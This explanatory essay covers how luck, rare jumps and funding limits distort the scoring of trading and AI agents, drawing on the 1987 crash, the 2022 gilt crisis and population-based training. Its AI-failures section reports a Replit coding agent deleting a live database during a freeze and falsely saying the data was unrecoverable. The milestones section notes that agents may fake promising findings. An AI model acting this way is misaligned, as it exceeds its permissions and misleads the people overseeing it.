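For the small model, the standard deviation of late rewards also fell, from 0.746 to 0.555. The larger model's gains are small enough to be luck. Going from four runs per task to eight raised GiGPO's success rate on the chores from 71.9 to 87.5 per cent, a bigger improvement than the correction produced.

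It is less clear that ECPO works for the reason given. After the adjustment, it divides the credits in each state by their spread, which makes them large again. In the experiments, it also gave a weight of at least one half to every state it used. With these settings, B's credit in the example is +0.67, more than GiGPO gave it. Training may instead be steadier because all runs that take the same action in a state share one credit. This changes the failed run's step-level credit from −2.65 to −0.22, so the agent is punished less for later bad luck.

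A later experiment suggests using both kinds of credit. In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model succeeded 86 per cent of the time when trained on the chores with whole-run credit alone, and 85 per cent with step-level credit alone. An equal mixture reached 93 per cent. Giving step-level credit more weight wherever the model had produced an unlikely response raised this to 97 per cent. The last figure comes from one training run, at the point where its test score was highest, so it is probably somewhat inflated.

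### What a few weeks of trading can show

The problem of luck is easy to see in markets. In October 2025, the research firm Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After nine days, DeepSeek's model had $22,031 and Alibaba's Qwen had $18,014, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. When the contest ended eight days later, Qwen had $12,231, DeepSeek had $10,489, and the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

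*Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, simulated random trading in the same assets with similar borrowing and trading frequency. About one random trader in ten did as well as the contest's leader had at the halfway stage. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is about 47 per cent. Nof1 had itself warned, in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, that early successes might be luck. An agent would need a yearly edge more than nine times its yearly volatility to reach a t-statistic of 2 in 17 days, by Merton's formula.

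In a later round, eight models competed in four two-week contests trading American technology shares. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. Two weeks is too short to rank the models, but it can reveal their trading habits. Under one set of instructions, Grok traded 158 times and Qwen 1,418 times, and heavy trading adds costs whatever the market does.

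Other live tests lasted a little longer or covered more agents. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that AI agents can trade profitably. One agent gained 41 per cent on Tesla shares, but no agent or model was consistently best. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran for 50 days and found that success in one market did not carry over to another. Either specialised skill or luck could produce this pattern.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed 3,505 agents that traded real money for 21 days, and a second group that traded mostly with simulated money over the following summer. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. Because the study covers thousands of agents, it is far better evidence about typical behaviour than a contest among six, though the 3,505 all traded the same twelve tokens in the same three weeks.

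### What longer tests add

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested trading agents on historical data covering two decades and more than 100 stocks. Earlier tests had been far smaller. FinMem's designers, for example, had tried their agent on five stocks for six months and reported a 62 per cent gain on Tesla. Li, Kim and colleagues reran FinMem over the same six months with two versions of GPT-4o, and it gained 20 per cent with one and 5 per cent with the other.

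On randomly selected stocks over the long period, holding the shares earned 6.7 per cent a year. FinMem lost 0.1 per cent a year, and another agent, FinAgent, earned 4.5 per cent. On stocks chosen for their recent rises, FinAgent earned 14.0 per cent and holding earned 9.9 per cent, but FinAgent's return was lower than holding's relative to the risk taken. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and lost heavily in falling ones.

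In historical tests, unlike live contests, a model may remember what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Memory should help an agent, so the poor long-run results are hard to dismiss, at least for the older models in that test.

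Wang tested six models in 91 runs that replayed three market periods: a rise in 2026, a fall in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. In some runs, Wang hid the companies' names and the dates from the models. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart.

Wang then estimated each run's alpha, the return left after accounting for the market and for broad styles such as growth shares. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2 points a year. With that much noise, an agent with a real alpha of 3 per cent a year would need about 23 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Alpha averaged −2.3 per cent a year across all the runs, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. This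 is better evidence that the group had no useful edge.

Scoring each trade separately gave a clearer answer. Over the five trading days after each of 9,101 purchases and sales, the agents' choices did 0.10 per cent worse than the index on average, with an interval from −0.30 to +0.09. After twenty days, the shares they had bought were 1.01 per cent ahead of the index and those they had sold were 0.94 per cent ahead, so choosing which to buy and which to sell had added almost nothing. These scores leave out most of the noise in a year's return, but they would also miss any skill that takes more than a month to affect returns.

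Large differences in skill can show up quickly. In forecasting tournaments run by Metaculus, a team of professionals beat a team of AI bots by a statistically significant 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance variation between questions would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

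### Why penalising losses rewards caution

A developer might try to make interim scores less volatile by penalising losses. Suppose an agent running a shop can follow a safe plan that earns exactly $20 a week, or a growth plan that averages $60 a week with a standard deviation of $100. If weekly earnings are independent and roughly normally distributed, the growth plan earns more over a year more than 99 per cent of the time.

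Now suppose the developer subtracts $3 from the score for every dollar lost in a losing week. The growth plan's weekly losses average about $17 across all weeks, so the penalty averages $51 and the plan's score falls to about $9. The agent learns to follow the safe plan and, on average, ends the year with about $2,000 less than it would have with the growth plan.

The size of the penalty also depends on how often the developer checks the scores, even though the growth plan and its final result stay the same. The plan's losses average about $78 a week when counted daily, because many days end in a loss even in a good week, but they are almost zero when counted once a year.

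The agent loses points when its balance falls but doesn't get them back when the balance recovers, so this penalty is not potential-based shaping. It reverses the mistake made with the bicycle and trains the agent to avoid any plan with setbacks.

In Wang's tests, a cautious agent could easily look skilled. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 1.4 per cent in 2022 while the index fell 18.6 per cent, but it had almost no exposure to the market, and its alpha was zero. In 2020, the same model gained 7.4 per cent while the index rose 17.2 per cent. An instruction to keep 30 per cent in cash in doubtful markets reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's largest fall from a peak by 9.4 points. Wang found that such rules changed how much stock the agents held, but not which stocks they picked.

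Some owners want steadier results, and caution is worth some lost return when an early loss could force the agent to close. Those are reasons to include risk in the final goal, weighted by how much expected return the owner would give up to avoid it. A record of low losses doesn't prove that an agent is safe, since the agent may still be exposed to a rare large loss.

If the aim is only to reduce noise, the developer can subtract a benchmark that the agent can't influence. Suppose two equally volatile shops on the same street have weekly profits with a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their profits has only a fifth of the variance of either one, so a given advantage over the neighbour takes a fifth as long to detect. In a simulation, the developer can give both choices the same random customers. As Zhang points out, sharing the random numbers can change the comparison's variance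 but not its average, so it doesn't favour the cautious choice.

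## What goes wrong when value arrives in jumps?

When an agent's results depend on many small chance events, a developer can measure their volatility within months and work out how long a fair test would take. This fails when a few large events account for most of the luck. An agent that has earned exactly $1 a month for a year appears to have no volatility, even if it runs a 1 per cent risk each month of losing $150.

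A jump is a change in value too sudden for anyone to respond to while it is happening. Financial economists can describe the damage precisely because many hedges depend on small adjustments as prices move.

### Copying an option in small steps

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price. Someone who owns a share and a put at $100 can't end up with less than $100, but still gains if the share rises. A trader who can't buy a suitable put can imitate one by moving money between shares and cash, which is called replication.

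Suppose a share costs $100 and moves up or down by $10 in each of two steps, and cash earns no interest. A trader starts with $105, held as half a share and $55 in cash. If the share rises to $110, the trader spends the $55 on another half share. If it falls to $90, the trader sells the half share and then has $100 in cash.

| Share price | Final value of the portfolio |
|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120 | $120 |
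| 100, 110, 100 | $100 |
| 100, 90, 100 | $100 |
| 100, 90, 80 | $100 |
| 100, then straight to 80 | $95 |

In the first four rows, the portfolio ends up worth the same as a share plus a put, and the extra $5 at the start is the price of the insurance. In the last row, the share price skips $90, where the trader would have sold, and the portfolio ends $5 below its floor.

Real prices move by irregular amounts, so every adjustment leaves a small error, which grows roughly with the square of the move. If a $1 move leaves an error of 1 cent, a $20 move leaves $4, but twenty $1 moves with an adjustment after each leave only 20 cents. The trader can expect errors of about that size and include them in the option's price. More frequent adjustment shrinks the unpredictable part. With n adjustments in a year, each error is proportional to 1/n, and n independent errors combine to about √n × 1/n =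 1/√n, so adjusting four times as often halves the typical error. The best-known formula for option prices, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, assumes continuous adjustment and no error.

*Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous* (Merton, 1976) added jumps in the share price that arrive at random, as when a company announces important news. Trading more often doesn't reduce the error a jump causes; a $20 jump leaves the same $4 error whether the trader adjusts every week or every second. As the share price moves, the value of a mixture of shares and cash changes along a straight line, while an option's value follows a curve. Frequent adjustment keeps the line touching the curve at the current price, but a jump moves the price to a point where the two are apart. Merton notes an exception when the price's only random movements are jumps of the same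 known proportion.

Merton also considers a trader who sells an option and hedges it this way. In quiet times the trader earns slightly more than the position's true average return, but at a jump the trader loses heavily. The buyer usually earns slightly less than average and occasionally makes a large gain. If the option is priced correctly, the quiet periods and the jumps offset each other on average. Merton adds that no finite volatility in the formula would have protected the seller from a jump, so the seller's losses don't come from underestimating volatility.

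### The insurance that pension funds bought

In the 1980s American pension funds used replication on a large scale, under the name portfolio insurance. According to Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987), insured assets grew from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years. A fund following a typical computer model would sell more than a fifth of its shares after the market fell 10 per cent, and buy when the market rose. Most insurers sold index futures instead of shares, because futures were cheaper and quicker to trade.

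Abken, in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, tested the method on past prices, with daily adjustments and a floor equal to the starting value. In 1974 an uninsured portfolio would have lost 25.9 per cent and an insured one would have gained 2.2 per cent. The protection reduced gains in good years. In 1975 the uninsured portfolio would have gained 33.9 per cent and the insured one 14.7 per cent. The method also limited losses in one fairly sharp drop, when the market fell 4.8 per cent on 11 September 1986. A simulated portfolio begun eight days earlier was down only 1 per cent that evening, against 5.9 per cent for the index over the same period, because it had less than a fifth of its money in shares when the market fell.

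### 19 October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady Commission, reconstructed the crash from trading records. Bad trade figures and a proposed tax on takeovers started a fall on Wednesday 14 October. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 per cent. The insurers needed to sell at least $12 billion under their models but had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

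Many shares did not open for trading in the first hour on Monday because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. By the close, the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6 per cent and the main index futures 29 per cent. Insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares. These sales were a small fraction of what their models required.

Prices on Monday fell, rallied for an hour before noon and fell again, rather than dropping all at once. But an insurer with billions of dollars still to sell couldn't keep up, so the day had the same effect on it as a jump. Whether a change counts as a jump depends on how quickly the person hedging can act. Abken describes a prominent insurer who hesitated because futures were so cheap relative to shares, waited for the gap to close, and ended up selling less than half the contracts the programme called for.

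Accounts differ on how far the insurance fell short. Abken writes that insured portfolios fell below their promised minimum values. But Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, maintains that most programmes met theirs, although many did worse than expected. Rubinstein was a founder of the firm that invented the technique, so he had a stake in the answer.

Rubinstein convincingly attributes the differences between programmes more to how much protection was already in place than to the trading done on the day. The S&P 500 index fell 20.5 per cent that Monday. Without trading, a fund with half its money in shares would have lost about 10 per cent, and one with 90 per cent in shares would have lost about 18 per cent.

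### Did the insurers cause the crash?

The Brady Commission concluded that portfolio insurers played a large part in the 1987 crash. In its account, they and a few mutual funds sold without regard to price, and other traders who expected those sales sold first. Prices fell further, and the insurers then had to sell more under their models. Their strategy had relied on what the commission called an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that there would always be buyers. Fischer Black, who developed the option formula with Myron Scholes, observed that the few very large sellers that day all seemed to follow rules that cut their holdings as prices fell.

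Rubinstein replied that portfolio insurance accounted for perhaps 12 per cent of the change in net sold positions on 19 October. He considered this too little to be a likely cause when so much else was worrying investors. The CFTC (1988) also rejected the "cascade theory", in which hedgers and arbitrage traders drive prices down in a spiral.

The two sides largely agree on the amount of selling. By the commission's own figures, the insurers accounted for about $6 billion of the $41 billion of shares and futures traded, or 15 per cent. They disagree about how far a given amount of selling can move prices, and a later model weakens Rubinstein's case. The money manager Bruce Jacobs (1997) reports in *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* that Rubinstein's business partner Hayne Leland and the economist Gerard Gennotte calculated in 1990 that insuring 5 per cent of the market could set off a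 30 per cent fall if other traders did not know about the insurance. Traders who mistake mechanical selling for bad news will lower their estimates of what shares are worth, when they might otherwise have bought.

*Jacobs Blames Portfolio Insurance* (Burr, 1997) reports Jacobs's view that portfolio insurance caused the crash and also helped drive the record rise before it. But portfolio insurance can't have been the whole cause, since the London market was already down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. It probably made a bad fall much worse.

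*Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, treats the crash as a case where using a model destroyed the conditions the model assumed. A small fund can sell after a fall without affecting the price, but when funds with $60 billion follow the same rule, their sales can produce the jump that the rule can't handle. Thousands of copies of one trading agent, all trained to cut their losses at the same point, would face the same danger.

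### A steady earner and a late success

Merton's option seller and buyer have counterparts when we score agents. Suppose one policy gains 1 unit in 99 per cent of months and loses 150 in the rest, while a research programme costs 1 unit every month and has a 2 per cent chance each month of a result worth 100.

| | Steady earner | Research programme |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly result | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51 | 0.02 × 100 − 1 = +1 |
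| Usual month | +1 | −1 |
| Years in which every month is like that | 0.99¹² = 89% | 0.98¹² = 78% |

A developer who judged the policy and the programme by one year of monthly scores would usually keep the money-losing policy and drop the profitable programme. Testing more agents and keeping the best ones doesn't help, because about 89 out of 100 steady earners will finish the year with a perfect record, and those 89 will all rank above an honest agent that earns a safe 0.50 a month.

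Waiting for more results helps little. By the formula in the previous section, the steady earner's losses would take about 289 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and the research programme's gains would take about 65 years. A record without losses is also weak evidence. The steady earner breaks even if it has a loss once in 151 months on average, and at that rate it would still have a 5 per cent chance of 451 straight monthly gains, or almost 38 years without a loss.

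### What the score has to include

Suppose the shop agent cancels the backup service for its accounts. This saves $50 but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of losing $10,000 before December. A score based on the cash so far is +50. A score that prices the risk is

50 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −$150

If the year passes safely, the expected loss shrinks to zero and the agent regains the $200 gradually. If the accounts are lost, its score falls by $10,000 minus whatever part of the $200 it had not yet regained. The later scores average zero, so −150 was the right score to give the decision on the day the agent made it.

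Jumps therefore do no harm on average if the score for each decision includes every future jump that the decision makes more or less likely:

score = gain so far + sum of (change in the jump's probability × value of the jump)

With this score, even a near-sighted learner will keep the backups. If the score counts only what has happened so far, a near-sighted learner will cancel them, because any loss will show up in a later week's score. A far-sighted learner can discover from cash alone that cancelling them is a mistake, but only if its training runs last until December. Even then, only one extra run in fifty will contain the loss.

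The formula is hard to use because a developer would have to know the probability of a rare event to within a fraction of a percentage point just to get the sign of the average right. If the steady earner's risk were 0.5 per cent a month instead of 1 per cent, its average result would be +0.245 instead of −0.51. Even a correct average would not protect an owner whom a single loss would ruin.

### Sudden failures and late successes in AI

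In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent more than a week building an application with Replit's coding agent and had publicly praised it. By Lemkin's account, the agent then deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything. It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, which turned out to be wrong. Daily scores for working features would have been high and accurate that week, but they would not have warned of the deletion. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. This reduces the size of the possible loss, which is often easier than estimating its probability.

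In Fu and colleagues' simulated task, an extreme counterpart of the research programme, more than 12 million runs failed before the first success. With an outcome reward alone, all of those runs would have looked equally worthless. On their longer mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer barely helped, but crediting intermediate points did.

### Milestones for late successes

A milestone is an intermediate result that changes the chance of final success. Suppose the research programme has a 20 per cent chance each month of a promising finding, and one promising finding in ten leads to the result worth 100. The chance of a finding that leads to that result is still 2 per cent a month. Each promising finding is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the developer credits the agent with 10 when the finding appears. If the follow-up succeeds, the agent gets another 90, and if it fails, the agent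 loses the 10.

Only 7 per cent of years now pass without a promising finding, while 78 per cent pass without a final success. If the developer scores the programme by its findings, the time needed to reach a t-statistic of 2 falls from 65 years to just over five.

This depends on the one-in-ten figure. If only 3 per cent of promising findings led anywhere, each would be worth 3, and the programme would lose 0.40 a month while its milestone scores still showed a gain of 1. The developer needs a record of earlier follow-ups to check the figure, but even if one in ten is right, fifty months of work would produce only about ten findings and one success. An agent might also learn to produce findings that merely look promising. Taking the credit back after a failed follow-up limits this if the learner gives enough weight to later penalties. Fu and colleagues could verify their milestones against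 a reference solution, which an open research problem doesn't have.

### Stress tests for hidden losses

A developer can stage a rare event instead of waiting for it. Suppose a simulator creates the conditions for the steady earner's loss in 20 per cent of months instead of 1 per cent. To keep the average at −0.51, the developer counts each bad month one-twentieth as much as before and each quiet month about 1.24 times as much. Detecting that average at a t-statistic of 2 then takes 188 simulated months instead of about 3,470.

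The weights require the true probability of an emergency, which the test can't measure. If the real risk is 0.5 per cent and the developer assumes 1 per cent, the test will reject a policy that makes money. A stress test can directly measure the size of the loss, including whether the agent makes an emergency better or worse, but only for emergencies that somebody thought of. A developer who had staged a supplier's bankruptcy and a fire would not have found out that an agent deletes databases.

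Developers can train on staged emergencies too, but they have to adjust for how rare real ones are. Without that adjustment, an agent that has a fire every few weeks in training will learn to spend far too much on insurance. Starting too many runs from difficult states can also make training unstable, as Huang and colleagues found with their learned optimizers.

### Failing a run for one critical error

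A stricter rule gives a run no reward if the agent makes a critical error, however well it did otherwise, so a year of small gains can't make up for a disaster. But if the rule is triggered only by actual damage, it doesn't make rare damage any easier to detect, and the steady earner still passes in 89 per cent of years.

The developer learns much more if the rule counts dangerous actions whether or not they cause lasting harm. Changing a live database during a freeze can count as a critical error even if someone recovers the data, and so can cancelling the backups even if the accounts survive. The developer then sees the error every time the agent makes it, instead of once in fifty times.

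But such a rule also forbids risks worth taking. If cancelling the backups saved $300 instead of $50, the shop would be $100 better off on average, yet the run would still fail under the rule. An agent can also avoid critical errors by doing very little, so the developer has to reward useful work enough to make inaction a poor choice. On long tasks, even a low rate of errors will fail many runs, which leaves the agent with few successes to learn from.

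If an error has already reduced the reward to zero, the agent gains nothing by limiting the damage or reporting it promptly. A developer can instead subtract a large fixed penalty and keep scoring the rest of the run, so that an agent that has deleted a database still earns more by restoring it. The penalty then has to be too large for ordinary gains to offset, so the developer still has to decide how much the disaster counts against those gains.

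## What goes wrong when funding is cut before the result arrives?

A plan that would pay off in December can still fail in March if the money runs out. The oil dealer with $5 in reserve would have failed this way, and a shortage of cash helped end Metallgesellschaft's hedge. *Shortfall Risk in Long-Term Hedging with Short-Term Futures Contracts* (Glasserman, 2001) distinguishes uncertainty about the final result from the risk of a cash shortfall at any time before it.

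Suppose a firm promises to deliver oil in a year at a fixed price and buys futures for the same amount and date. With this hedge, the price of oil at the end of the year no longer matters to the firm, but if the price falls in the spring, the firm will face margin calls that it would not have faced without the hedge.

### How large the shortfall can get

Now suppose the firm delivers a million barrels evenly over the year. The oil price follows a driftless random walk, so its next change averages zero whatever has happened before, and its change over a year has a standard deviation of $10. We ignore interest and renewal gaps.

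With a full hedge, the firm always holds a barrel of futures for each barrel it has not yet delivered. If the price has fallen by $1 since the start, the firm is $1 short on each of those barrels, because the futures have already lost the money and the deliveries have not yet earned it back. After a fraction t of the year, 1 − t million barrels remain, and the price change so far has a standard deviation of $10 × √t. The standard deviation of the firm's cash, in millions of dollars, is therefore

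10(1 − t)√t

The uncertainty in the fully hedged firm's cash position is zero at the start and at the end, and it peaks at $3.8 million after four months. Without a hedge, the uncertainty is 10√(t³/3), which is lower at first but grows to $5.8 million by the end. The fully hedged firm has the more uncertain cash position for the first seven and a half months.

A smaller hedge reduces the peak but leaves some uncertainty at the end:

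| Hedge, as a share of the barrels still to deliver | Largest standard deviation during the year | Standard deviation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.8m | $5.8m |
| Full | $3.8m | 0 |
| 63 per cent throughout | $2.1m | $2.1m |
| Schedule with the lowest possible peak | $2.0m | $2.0m |

Larcher and Leobacher (2003), in *An optimal Strategy for Hedging with Short‐Term Futures Contracts*, solved the problem in the last row exactly for a simple price model of this kind. In the example, the firm starts by hedging the 64 per cent of the barrels it will deliver first. It adds no cover for about eleven weeks, then extends the hedge to cover every remaining barrel by the middle of the year. The peak is roughly half that of the full hedge. A constant 63 per cent hedge does almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from starting with a smaller hedge.

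Leobacher (2008), in *On a class of optimization problems emerging when hedging*, extended the result to positive interest rates and to prices that tend to return to an average. A firm may also want to limit the uncertainty at the end. *Managing risk with short term futures contracts*, a 2009 dissertation, proves that for any such limit, exactly one schedule has the lowest risk along the way.

Other work accounts for the funding limit when choosing the hedge. *Optimal dynamic hedging using futures under a borrowing constraint* (2002) finds that a limit on borrowing makes a firm's best hedge substantially smaller, especially over long horizons, which may help explain why firms hedge so little. In *Hedging with Bitcoin Futures*, Alexander, Deng and Zou (2021) study exchanges that can close a position without notice when its collateral runs low. Their hedger tries to reduce both the variance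 of the result and the probability of being closed out.

### Why a loss limit closes so many good positions

The standard deviation at each moment doesn't give the probability that a hedger's cash will run out at some point. Kolb, Gay and Hunter (1985), in *Liquidity Requirements for Financial Futures Investments*, modelled the chance that a futures trader exhausts a cash reserve within a given time. For a driftless random walk that moves in small steps, a short argument gives this probability.

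Suppose a position starts at zero and its owner closes it if it ever falls to −a. Imagine letting every position run on after it touches the limit. From there, it is as likely to finish above −a as below it, since upward and downward moves are equally likely. So half of the positions that touch the limit finish below it. And every position that finishes below the limit must have touched it on the way. Therefore

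chance of touching −a = 2 × chance of finishing below −a

If the limit is one standard deviation of the final result, about 16 per cent of positions would finish below it, but 32 per cent would touch it at some point. So half of the positions the owner closes would have finished above the limit.

The owner makes fewer of these mistakes by checking less often. Over a year, the owner would close about 28 per cent of the positions with weekly checks, about 24 per cent with monthly checks, and 16 per cent with a single check at the end.

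Closing a driftless position costs nothing on average, because the recoveries that the owner misses balance the further losses. The balance changes if the position tends to gain or lose. The next table measures the average final result in standard deviations, with the limit still at −1:

| Average final result | Closed at the limit | Would have finished below it | Share of closed positions that would have finished above it |
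|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | 32% | 16% | 50% |
| +1 | 9% | 2% | 75% |

The reason to have the limit is that it closes most of the bad positions and few of the good ones, but closing a good position is usually a mistake.

A loss limit turns some of the noise from temporary losses into bias, because a stopped trial never reaches its final result. In the driftless case, where no trial has any skill, the surviving trials still finish 0.46 standard deviations above zero on average, so a developer who looks only at them will wrongly infer skill. Recording each stopped trial as a loss of one standard deviation brings the average back to zero, but it would still understate the results of a plan that tends to recover.

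The bias is strongest against plans that lose money at first. With an $800 limit, the agent can't make the $900 supplier deal in any trial, so running ten thousand trials instead of ten would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

### The British pension funds of September 2022

Many British pension schemes owe fixed or inflation-linked pensions for decades. When interest rates rise, the present value of those pensions falls, because less money set aside today is enough to pay them. Schemes hedge against rate changes with long-dated government bonds, called gilts, whose prices also fall when rates rise. Many bought them partly with borrowed money, which is called leveraged liability-driven investment, or LDI.

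Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £100 million. It has £60 million in shares and property and puts another £20 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £40 million and holds £60 million of gilts. The lender requires the gilts to be worth no more than three times the fund's own money. A rise of one percentage point in gilt yields reduces the value of both the gilts and the pensions owed by about 20 per cent.

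| £ million | At first | Yields rise 1 point | Yields fall back, gilts kept | Yields fall back, half the gilts sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions owed | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Shares and property | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gilts | 60 | 48 | 60 | 30 |
| Borrowing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Deficit | 20 | 12 | 20 | 26 |

The rise in yields improves the scheme's position by £8 million. But the fund's own money has shrunk from £20 million to £8 million, and it now holds gilts worth six times that. Either the scheme pays in £8 million quickly or the fund has to sell £24 million of gilts. If the fund sells and yields then return to where they started, the scheme ends up £6 million worse off than if nothing had happened.

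On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year government bonds (gilts) rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent by the morning of 28 September. The Bank of England calculated that the rise over four days was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds asked pension schemes for cash and sold gilts, which pushed yields up further and led to more demands for cash. The pressure was greatest in pooled funds, each shared by many small schemes. Pooled funds were only 10 to 15 per cent of the LDI market, but the trustees of these schemes were often slow to send money.

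The Bank learned that funds might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time, in a market that had recently traded about £12 billion a day. On 28 September it offered to buy up to £5 billion a day until 14 October, and the 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day. It bought £19.3 billion in all. Unlike the funds, the Bank could wait to sell, and it had sold everything at a profit by January 2023.

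Many critics, including senior officials at the Bank, mainly blame poorly managed borrowing. The scheme in the example could have had the same hedge without debt by holding £60 million of gilts and only £20 million of shares and property. Its deficit would still have shrunk by £8 million, and no lender could have demanded cash. The debt paid for an extra £40 million of riskier investments.

The amount of borrowing also determines how large a shock a fund can survive. If a one-point rise in yields takes 20 per cent off the value of gilts, a fund that holds L times its own money in gilts loses all of that money after a rise of 5/L points. That is 1.7 points for a fund holding three times its own money and 0.7 points for one holding seven times. In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise of about 2.5 points, which would limit the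 fund in this example to holding twice its own money in gilts.

The critics are largely right, because a hedge made without borrowed money would have survived September without help. But two schemes with the same debt could fare very differently depending on how fast they could raise cash, so borrowing alone doesn't explain which hedges failed.

### Investors who leave after a loss

Investors can also withdraw their money early from a fund that has no debts. *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2015) credits Shleifer and Vishny (1997) with the first model of the link between asset prices and the capital of arbitrageurs, traders who profit when a wrong price corrects itself. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, investors judge a manager by recent returns, so a manager can lose funding just as the opportunity improves.

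Suppose a fund spends $100 million on shares at $80 that will eventually be worth $100. The price first falls to $60, reducing the holding's value to $75 million. The expected gain has risen from 25 to 67 per cent, but the investors see a 25 per cent loss and withdraw $25 million, so the fund sells a third of its shares at $60. When the price reaches $100, the remaining shares are worth $83 million. Including the $25 million they withdrew, the investors have $108 million, when they would have had $125 million if they had waited. The sale may also push the price below $60 and cause losses at other funds.

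The investors may be acting reasonably, because they can't see that the shares are worth $100. A manager who had chosen badly would give the same explanation for the loss. A developer has the same difficulty judging an agent that says its supplier deal will pay off by Christmas.

Gromb and Vayanos cite evidence that such sales are costly, since shares sold by mutual funds facing extreme withdrawals went on to do unusually well. In their model, arbitrageurs face a collateral requirement instead of impatient investors. After a shock destroys some of their capital, price gaps widen, the remaining capital earns more, and the arbitrageurs gradually recover their losses. The gaps widen most in trades that take longest to pay off. A fund that has already closed can't benefit from the recovery.

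A fund manager who expects investors to withdraw money after a loss has a reason to avoid trades that may lose money before they make a profit. Training an AI agent with a loss limit, or with a penalty for weeks that end in a loss, creates the same incentive.

### Stopping weak AI trials

AI developers often run many training trials side by side and stop the weak ones to save computing power. In successive halving, the developer runs every trial for a short time, drops the worse half, runs the rest for twice as long, and repeats until one remains.

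Suppose each of 64 trials takes 64 days of computing to finish. All 64 run for one day, 32 continue to day 2, 16 to day 4, and so on, until one reaches day 64. The total is 256 days. Running every trial to the end would take 4,096 days, so successive halving uses a sixteenth of the computing.

The saving depends on dropping most trials very early. In the shop, any cut before week 26 would put the new supplier at a disadvantage. Hyperband, a widely used extension, reduces this risk by repeating the process with different dates for the first cut, including one run in which every trial continues to the end.

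### Replacing weak trials with copies of strong ones

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that trains a group of networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. From time to time, the method replaces the weights and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training.

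The method finishes in the time of a single training run and concentrates computing power on promising networks. It can also find settings that change during training. In one example, two learners must each correct two numbers, but each learner's settings let it correct only one. Both reach about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2 when trained separately. If one copies the other's progress and then corrects the second number, it can come close to 1.2. Jaderberg and colleagues report that the method sped up learning and improved final results in games, trained image generators stably, and matched or beat carefully tuned schedules in translation.

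They also call the method "inherently greedy". The learning rate is an example. Cutting a high learning rate quickly lowers the loss, as in the valley example, even when the cut comes too early. A network that happens to cut its rate therefore soon has a lower loss than networks that haven't. At the next comparison, the method replaces the weakest of those with copies of it. After a few rounds, no network with a high learning rate is left, so nobody finds out how well one would have done by the end of training.

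### The 2021 repair: test what a network could become

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) confirmed in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* that the original method starts cutting the learning rate almost immediately. Their fix, FIRE PBT, divides the networks into groups. It still selects networks in the first group by current accuracy, but it selects those in the other groups by how useful their progress would be to the next group down.

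To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator does the following:

1. It copies what a network in one group has learned.
2. It continues training with the settings of the best network in the next group down, which typically has a lower learning rate.
3. It records how fast accuracy improves. The faster the improvement, the better the original network's score.
4. If it improves significantly faster than the lower group's network, that network takes over what the evaluator has learned.

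A network with a high learning rate can now get credit for the accuracy it would reach after that rate is cut. In the valley example, the same test would switch the large-rate run to the small rate for 20 steps and measure how quickly the loss falls. The method compares two networks only over stretches where their accuracy was similar, because improvement from a low starting point isn't comparable to improvement from a high one.

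The researchers tested it by tuning the learning rate of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. After each experiment, they trained a new network with the schedule the method had found. Average accuracy on test images was as follows:

| Method | Networks and evaluators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original population-based training | 50 | 71.7% |
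| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Schedule designed by hand | 50 | 76.6% |

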